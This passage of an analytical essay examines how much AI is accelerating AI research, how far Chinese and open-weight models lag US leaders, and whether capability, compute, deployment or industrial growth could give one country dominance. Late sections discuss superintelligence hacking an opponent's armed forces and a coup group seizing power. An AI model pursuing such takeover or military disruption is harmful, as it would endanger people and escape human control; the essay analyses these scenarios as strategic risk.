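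These tests measure whether AI can replace a researcher, but λx doesn't require that, because a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to do their job alone. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol *post-trained* a smaller model, Luna (refined its behaviour after its main training), by itself after an OpenAI researcher gave it a fairly vague instruction to do so. Another OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have worked on such a task.

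#### The pace at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. METR published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

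METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On an index of capabilities, the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain.

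Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that might speed up other AI developers. The removal is a good reason to doubt the exact figures, but it is also an example of the hoarding Kokotajlo had in mind.

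Anthropic had been more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in an August document, the company described the effect of AI on its research as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the document stated this less confidently, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

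#### Why researchers must have sped up by more

If progress has doubled, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is a researcher at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Progress in AI comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup has to come from software. For overall progress to be twice as fast, software has to improve three times as fast if it used to contribute half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it contributed two-thirds.

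Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, software progress grows with the square root of each. To triple software progress without more computing power, researchers would have to get nine times as much done. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, she puts this factor at 4 to 9.

Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need more and more help from AI to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now makes them about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff have informally put the figure at about 12. The two numbers are surprisingly close, but people are not always good at judging how much a tool helps them. Cotra's estimate also starts from METR's doubling, so it does not confirm that the doubling is real.

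The same reasoning explains why a doubling need not lead to an intelligence explosion. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would gradually slow again as discoveries became harder. The acceleration can feed on itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the added difficulty of the next improvement slows it down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

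Work that is hard to check may be a bottleneck. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published later in November, presents METR's new tests of publicly available models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. If research increasingly depends on choosing the right question, help with coding and experiments may stop being enough. Still, METR found the doubling at a company whose models presumably had similar weaknesses, so poor judgement has not prevented a large speed-up so far.

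### Who gets the speed-up

AI can speed up research a great deal without making λx positive, because λx describes the gap between two developers, not the pace of either. λx depends on how much sooner the leader benefits from AI.

If two developers follow the same path six months apart, the follower starts half a year of progress behind, measured at the original pace. The leader's AI then doubles the leader's pace. The follower's pace doubles six months later, when it reaches the same level, and by then it is a full year of progress behind. After that, both move at the doubled pace and the gap stays constant. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the capability lead has doubled once even though the clock-time lead has been six months throughout.

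If the follower can instead rent the leader's best model as soon as it exists, both double their pace of research on the same day. The follower is still behind by what used to be six months of progress, but it now needs only three months to reach the leader's current position.

A single doubling therefore cannot make a lead grow indefinitely. The lead keeps growing only if the leader's pace keeps rising as its AI improves and the follower gets each increase later. METR's estimate compares two periods, so it does not show whether the pace will keep rising.

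In the assessment's one comparison with other companies, the acceleration was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, instead of 1.9. The difference may mean that Anthropic is pulling away from the others. Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR, that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. FutureSearch notes that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. Google and Anthropic define their thresholds differently, so this does not establish that Google's researchers get less help from AI than Anthropic's.

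The evidence makes it likely that AI is greatly speeding up research at one or more leading developers. This makes a positive λx more plausible than it was when Kokotajlo wrote, but nobody has measured it. Measuring λx would require knowing whether the follower's researchers have tools as good as the leader's. Anthropic's staff report a 12-fold speed-up from internal models, which the company's rivals cannot rent.

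## How far apart AI developers are at each stage

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available *reasoning model*, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts R1 130 days behind o1-preview, the interval between the two releases.

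### One method, from o1 to R1

Both companies used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to do what scored well. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives the recipe. The company started with a model that could already write fluent text and gave it problems in mathematics and programming. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and a simple program scored them, for instance by checking the final number. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

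advantage = (score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers, with all their intermediate steps, more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. Trained this way, without being shown how to reason, an early version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 71% correct on a set of American competition problems.

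OpenAI had published no such recipe. It said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think, but it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked but still had to find a way to do it. DeepSeek already had its method of comparing answers within a group, published seven months before o1-preview. Many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on a second model that graded each step, or on a search through branching lines of reasoning. DeepSeek tried both without much success. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that released a comparable model on the same day as R1, also used neither. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

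The timing suggests that o1 prompted other developers to release reasoning models. DeepSeek previewed its R1 model 69 days after o1-preview, Alibaba followed about a week later, and Google followed in December. It would be a strange coincidence if all three had been about to release one anyway. But 69 days is very little time to build a reasoning model from nothing, so DeepSeek had presumably begun some of the work earlier. It probably developed its method largely on its own, but OpenAI's success probably strongly influenced its decision to put serious resources behind it.

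OpenAI's head start was also longer than 130 days. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve some school mathematics. Later reports described Q* as a forerunner of o1. R1 came out 14 months after the Reuters report. As with earlier near-simultaneous inventions, outsiders don't know when either company had the idea.

### How many months behind the models are

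An *open-weight* model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is a rough guide to China's lag behind the United States.

Raschka measures an open model's lag by taking its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and 52 days when it announced the model on 23 October, the date given in Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1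 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower's next release.

Epoch AI averages the lag over many days so that the result does not depend on a single date. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average was four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

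The average lag depends on how Epoch defines "significantly". Epoch's index combines results from many *benchmarks*, or standard tests, and every score has a margin of error. Epoch estimates this margin by redrawing its results at random many times and recalculating the index. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the redrawings, so it can count as level with a model that is very probably better. If Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the other model's, the average lag would be six months.

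The capability gap also supports the longer figure. The open models were 8 points behind on average, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, and at that pace, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months.

Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. This is longer than the lag for open models, partly because the American company Meta made some of the best open models in the earlier years.

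The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), a government body that tests AI models, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026. It borrowed its method from the design of examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties by fitting them to test results, and compares the Chinese model, V4 Pro, with the trend in American models. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on tasks where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time.

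#### Why benchmarks can understate the gap

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek chose which results to report, while CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included two whose questions are not public. On a public test of graduate-level science, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

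A developer can train its model for a public test, deliberately or not. Public tests also become too easy, and once both models score above 90%, they can differ only slightly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same pattern in another Chinese model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and placed it between two of Anthropic's recent models in coding. CAISI judged it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. CAISI may somewhat overestimate the lags, since with only two private tests a single result can change the estimate a good deal, but its choice of tests is harder for a developer to exploit.

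In July 2026 several commentators concluded that China's lag had almost gone. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) judged that Moonshot's new model had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, argued that the conventional lag of six to eight months no longer held. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counts 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, of which Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 and Fable 5 in 12. But when the British and American governments tested Kimi K3's ability to attack computer systems, it did significantly worse than the newest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

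China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Percentages are a poor way to express such a gap. The 8-point gap on Epoch's index is only about 5% of GPT-5.5's score, yet OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Even the order of the models depends on the index. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October. That same week, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, level with Fable 5.1. The three leading American developers were therefore much closer to one another than to the typical follower in these comparisons.

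#### From months to capability

The capability gaps behind these lags are considerable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) converts the lag between open and closed models from months into a ratio of task lengths. It uses METR's data on the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. Mozilla puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can.

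Mozilla also finds that the open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, and Epoch found that the average lag grew from three months to four.

Estimates of how far open models lag in computer security disagree about both the size of the gap and its trend. The UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and NDTV adds that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's October 2026 estimate is six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Outside security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

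### Computing capacity

The United States is further ahead of China in computing capacity than in models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimated that as of March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers and China had about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the sample. The five-to-one ratio is approximate because the sample covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity and Chinese owners may disclose less. Export controls on chips and lithography machines limit how fast China can close the gap.

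Individual companies can be compared by how much computation went into particular models. These figures come from Epoch AI, which marks the first three estimates as speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training computation (10²⁴ operations) | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 15 | 144.9 |
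| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Moonshot's model came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the computation, and slightly passed Grok 4 with about an 86th of Grok 4's. The gap between the models was therefore much smaller than the gap in computing. Training methods had improved in the meantime, and a follower benefits from every improvement that becomes known before it starts. But beyond the final training run, the leader also needs its extra chips for experiments and to serve customers, and the table includes neither.

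### Distillation

Followers can also shorten the lag by *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, throws away the answers that fail a check, and trains its own model on the rest. If the stronger model displays its reasoning, the follower can train on that too.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares copying a method with copying its results. A mid-sized Alibaba model solved 47% of the competition problems after DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. So a developer with a model of that size would have gained much more from imitating R1 than from repeating R1's training.

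On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), but that defence does not address the complaint about the terms.

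Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The amount of copying does not show how much it helped the copier, because even a small number of good examples can improve a model a lot. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. In early 2025 a Stanford-led group had trained a mid-sized model on just 1,000 questions with answers from a Google reasoning model, and it roughly matched o1-preview on competition mathematics.

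A better test might be to look at subjects in which American companies restrict what their models will answer. A follower that depends on distillation should be weaker there because it has less to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results in computer security. But CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was six months behind overall and only about four months behind in security. On this evidence, distillation seems more likely to be one factor among several, though its importance may differ between companies.

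However much distillation helps followers, they can use it only on models they can access, which excludes models a developer keeps internal. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

### Models the public cannot use

All the lags above compare models that outsiders can test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind.

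One participant in the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* claims that a Chinese model released in April was less than two months behind. Another replies that Anthropic had Mythos internally in February, before announcing it, and that the true gap is about six months if that model is counted.

On a test of building attacks from known software flaws in CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points. GPT-5.5, the best generally available model CAISI listed, earned 41%, and Mythos Preview, a restricted model, earned 57%. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the gap, from about 20 percentage points to 36.

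Nobody outside the companies can continuously measure the gap between their internal and released models, and that gap may soon grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If the pause lasts, followers will appear to catch up on every public index, even if Anthropic's internal models are extending their lead.

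### Revenue and users

Developers differ far more in revenue than in their models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current revenue scaled to a full year, at more than $65 billion in August 2026. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022. If it doubles again in 2026, Anthropic will still be earning about 300 times as much.

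This revenue gap looks quite different when measured as a lag. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $100 million at the end of 2023, so by the method used for models, Z.ai was roughly a year and a half behind. But if Z.ai's revenue doubled every year, it would need more than nine years to grow from its 2025 level to Anthropic's August 2026 level. Gan's distinction between the calendar lag and the time needed to catch up therefore matters much more for revenue than for models.

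Revenue exaggerates the difference in use, because anyone can run an open model without paying its developer. Fireworks, which mainly runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion *tokens* (short pieces of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI handled for software developers at the end of March, though the Fireworks figure is more recent, which favours it, and the OpenAI figure excludes ChatGPT. Z.ai is also small compared with Alibaba or ByteDance. Chinese prices are lower too, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than an American model of similar ability on five of seven tests.

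Cloutier and colleagues also write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, in contrast to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. That is an exaggeration, since many Chinese companies and public bodies adopted R1 within weeks. But R1 did not take much business from the American developers, despite being only 130 days behind.

The United States has the best AI models but not the highest share of users. Microsoft estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) that 28% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, which ranked the country 24th in the world. The figure was 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore, neither of which builds models that compete with the leaders. Like other counts of adopters, these figures do not measure how heavily people use AI.

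### Gains that shrink on the way

A change at one stage may have little effect at the next. In November 2026 Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The effect is presumably small partly because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay. The estimate comes from a model of the future and could be well off, but it suggests that a rival that gained six weeks in training could gain much less in capability.

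Something similar happens when programmers use AI. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that coding takes a share *f* of the work on each release, that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. The time per release falls to

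1 − *f* + *f*/2.8

of what it was. Releases rise by 30% if this equals 1/1.3, which gives an *f* of about 0.36. The figures therefore make sense if a little over a third of the work is coding and the rest is deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and so on. On the same assumptions, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. A company with much better coding tools than its rival could have a large lead in code and a modest one in products, until it also speeds up the other work.

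The table sets the gaps side by side. The computing figures are the oldest and the likeliest to have changed.

| Stage | Measure | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | First public reasoning models | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 4 months between releases; gap at conception unknown |
| Trained models, United States | Epoch AI's index, October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, level | Google | Small |
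| Trained models, open-weight | Artificial Analysis index, 3 December 2026 | Anthropic's closed models | Moonshot | 3 months |
| Trained models, China | CAISI's tests, April and June 2026 | United States | DeepSeek and Z.ai | 8 and 6 months |
| Computer security | Epoch AI's security index, October 2026 | Closed models | Z.ai | 6 to 7 months |
| Unreleased models | Test of building software attacks, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, 57% | GPT-5.5, 41%; GLM-5.2, 21% | 16 and 36 points |
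| Computing capacity | Share of sampled AI supercomputers, March 2025 | United States, 75% | China, 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Revenue | Anthropic annualised, August 2026; Z.ai for 2025 | Anthropic, over $65 billion | Z.ai, $105 million | About 600 to 1 |
| Adoption | Working-age people using generative AI, late 2025 | United Arab Emirates, 64% | United States, 28% | 36 points |

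## Which stage would decide an AI advantage

The United States is a few months ahead of China in AI models and has several times as much computing capacity, but it ranked only 24th in the share of people using AI. Which of these gaps could lead to domination depends on which stage matters most. People disagree about whether that stage is capability, computing capacity, deployment or industrial growth. Part of the disagreement is about how far AI will follow the path of earlier technologies from a first working version to large-scale use.

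### From one copy to a million

Every atomic bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium, which is why the American arsenal grew so slowly at first. A trained AI model is a file, so copying it costs almost nothing, and each copy has all the skill of the original without further training.

Running many copies of a model takes a lot of computing power, but a developer that can train a leading model usually has enough to do it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and generating text takes about two. The chips used for training can therefore generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on in the same amount of time. If a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, its chips could generate 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 10 million a second. That is enough for a million copies generating ten tokens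 a second each. The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but the developer could still run a great many copies. This makes scaling up very quick for work done on a computer.

Theft also works differently for AI. Samuel Slater's knowledge was valuable in America because Americans had not been able to make spinning machines work from plans alone. Someone who steals an AI model's weights gets the skill along with the design, but still needs enough chips and electricity to run as many copies as the owner can.

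AI has no such shortcut in the physical world. A model can design a drone factory in an afternoon, but it needs robots, machines or people to build it.

### A threshold in capability

Bostrom and Aschenbrenner both think that the first project to reach superintelligence could quickly obtain whatever else it needed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of an AI system's improvement with a simple ratio:

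rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of further improvement

At first, people supply most of the effort to improve the system. After a point called the *crossover*, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement increases the effort available for the next. If effort rises in proportion to the system's capability and the difficulty of improving it stays the same, capability grows exponentially. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to capability, growth is linear.

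Bostrom expected difficulty to fall, if anything, and concluded that a fast or moderately fast transition was likely. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book, and its writer does not think the argument holds. Katja Grace adds in a comment in her reading group that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that it is improving about as fast then.

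Aschenbrenner, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences. The American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided weapons and other equipment. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give the same advantage.

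Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect a follower. Better sensors might find its submarines, tiny drones might sabotage its missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained.

The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the coalition's members had spent years manufacturing their weapons and training people to use them, and they bombed Iraq for five weeks before the ground war began. A country that had invented the guided bomb a month before the war would have had none to use. Aschenbrenner's drones and interceptors would also take time to produce, because a country would need enormous numbers of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who judge from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly.

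Hacking supports Aschenbrenner's argument better, since it needs no factory. He suggests that the first superintelligent systems might shut down an opponent's armed forces by hacking before anyone had deployed AI widely. But they would need to be able to reach the important military systems, and governments try to keep the controls of nuclear weapons separate from other networks. Defenders could also use their own, slightly weaker AI to find and repair flaws first.

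A capability lead would decide the outcome only if the leader could turn it into a means of action before the follower reached the same level. A six-month lead may be enough for a cyberattack that takes three months to prepare, but not for a drone industry that takes three years to build, unless the lead keeps growing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They think progress will be fastest in subjects such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where researchers need long or expensive experiments, as in drug development.

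One prediction of this kind has been partly tested. Anthropic wrote in a pitch to investors, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that companies with the best 2025 and 2026 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In early December 2026, the best open Chinese model was about three months behind Anthropic's on a public index. The prediction was about later models, so it could still come true, but followers were certainly still competing.

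### Computing capacity

Computing capacity could decide an AI advantage because chips limit both the training of the next model and the number of copies that can run. According to *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, if AI can do most or all labour, the amount of AI a country can run will matter to its economic power much as the size of its workforce does now. American export controls on chips reflect a similar belief.

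*Mutually Assured Deregulation* presents the main evidence against this, which is that America's advantages in computing and investment have not produced a lasting gap in capability. The paper puts American AI computing infrastructure at about ten times China's, twice the ratio in the supercomputer data described earlier. The United States also attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

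A feature of Gan's model suggests why a large computing lead might give only a small lead in models. In the model, developers divide their computing between customers, capability research and safety research, and capability advances at this rate:

pace of progress = research productivity of the current model × √(computing used for research)

The square root is an assumption. It means a country with ten times as much computing for research advances only about 3.2 times as fast. Research productivity rises tenfold as capability goes from 0 to 1, so a rival whose models are 0.5 ahead on that scale could advance just as fast with a tenth of the computing.

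Ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of an AI model, so a computing lead could matter much more for using AI than for inventing the next model. A benchmark that tests one copy at a time would not measure this advantage. But as long as people do most of the work in an economy, even a large difference in the number of copies has a limited effect.

Computing can be decisive only if the follower also cannot buy or build enough of it in time. Aschenbrenner doubted in 2024 that China would face this problem. He thought its less advanced chips, which offered perhaps a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's for the same money, would be good enough. He expected electricity to be the harder limit on the largest data centres, and over the previous decade China had built about as much generating capacity as the entire United States had. China's trouble with lithography machines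 is a reason to doubt the chips more than he did, though a government willing to pay several times the market price can make up for a good deal of inefficiency.

### Deployment

Ding's account of great powers implies that the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy will gain most from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption. They expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because people, organisations and laws change slowly. If so, a few months' lead in models will have disappeared long before either country has made full use of them.

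Many AI researchers have also expected a long delay between capability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. These dates are not very reliable, because changing the wording of a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years and the respondents had not yet seen a reasoning model. But a wording effect of that size would explain only a small part of the 69-year gap.

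The post introducing RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* goes further and suggests that a leader may not need the best models at all: "Winning the deployment and infrastructure races may suffice." Sytsma's simulations support this only modestly, because nearly all the runs that reached a hundredfold income gap involved self-improving AI. In the few others, the leader relied almost entirely on reinvesting in hardware, and deployment alone hardly ever sufficed. Those few runs also took longer to reach the gap, with a median of about 14.5 years compared with 10 for the runs with self-improving AI.

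AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies because it can do some of the reorganising itself. Manufacturers had to rebuild their factories to benefit fully from electric motors, but an AI system that can do an entire office job could use the same files, email and software as the person it replaces. Lower costs will encourage this. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* notes that AI is already far cheaper than people at transcription and routine translation, and that the cost of any given level of capability falls quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the rules a clerk works under are harder to replace than the clerk, and that hospitals, banks and courts will still need permission, insurance and someone to blame.

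Even if they are right about the whole economy, domination might require only a few users to adopt the technology. An AI developer can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training, and an intelligence agency doesn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt it. Slow deployment would therefore be a more reliable protection against a quick economic takeover than against a quick military one.

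### Industrial growth

Tom Davidson makes the case for industrial growth in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But once AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more chips and robots, which are more labour, which produces more output. A larger economy may then grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

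Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where *Y₀* is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and the others, which trade only with each other, have 40%. By the time the leader's output has grown tenfold, the others' output has grown 2.5 times and the leader has 86% of the total. If the leader starts with 25%, as the United States would today, the formula works against it. When the rest of the world has grown tenfold, the leader has grown 1.4 times and its share has fallen below 5%. (The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of the process.)

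A country or trading bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share. He says that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. He presumably multiplied the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, taking it from 1:3 to 8:3, since multiplying a 25% share by eight would give 200%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

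No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be costly. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere for a time. But if output later doubles every year or faster, a government might accept that loss in return for permanent dominance.

#### Would copying keep up?

One objection that Davidson finds fairly convincing is that followers could copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by selling their services abroad. For example, an American AI might tell German workers how to build new robots in a German factory, which would leave the robots in Germany. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid many of these profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps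 by a bloc of democracies against authoritarian states, or by a small group that had seized power in a coup.

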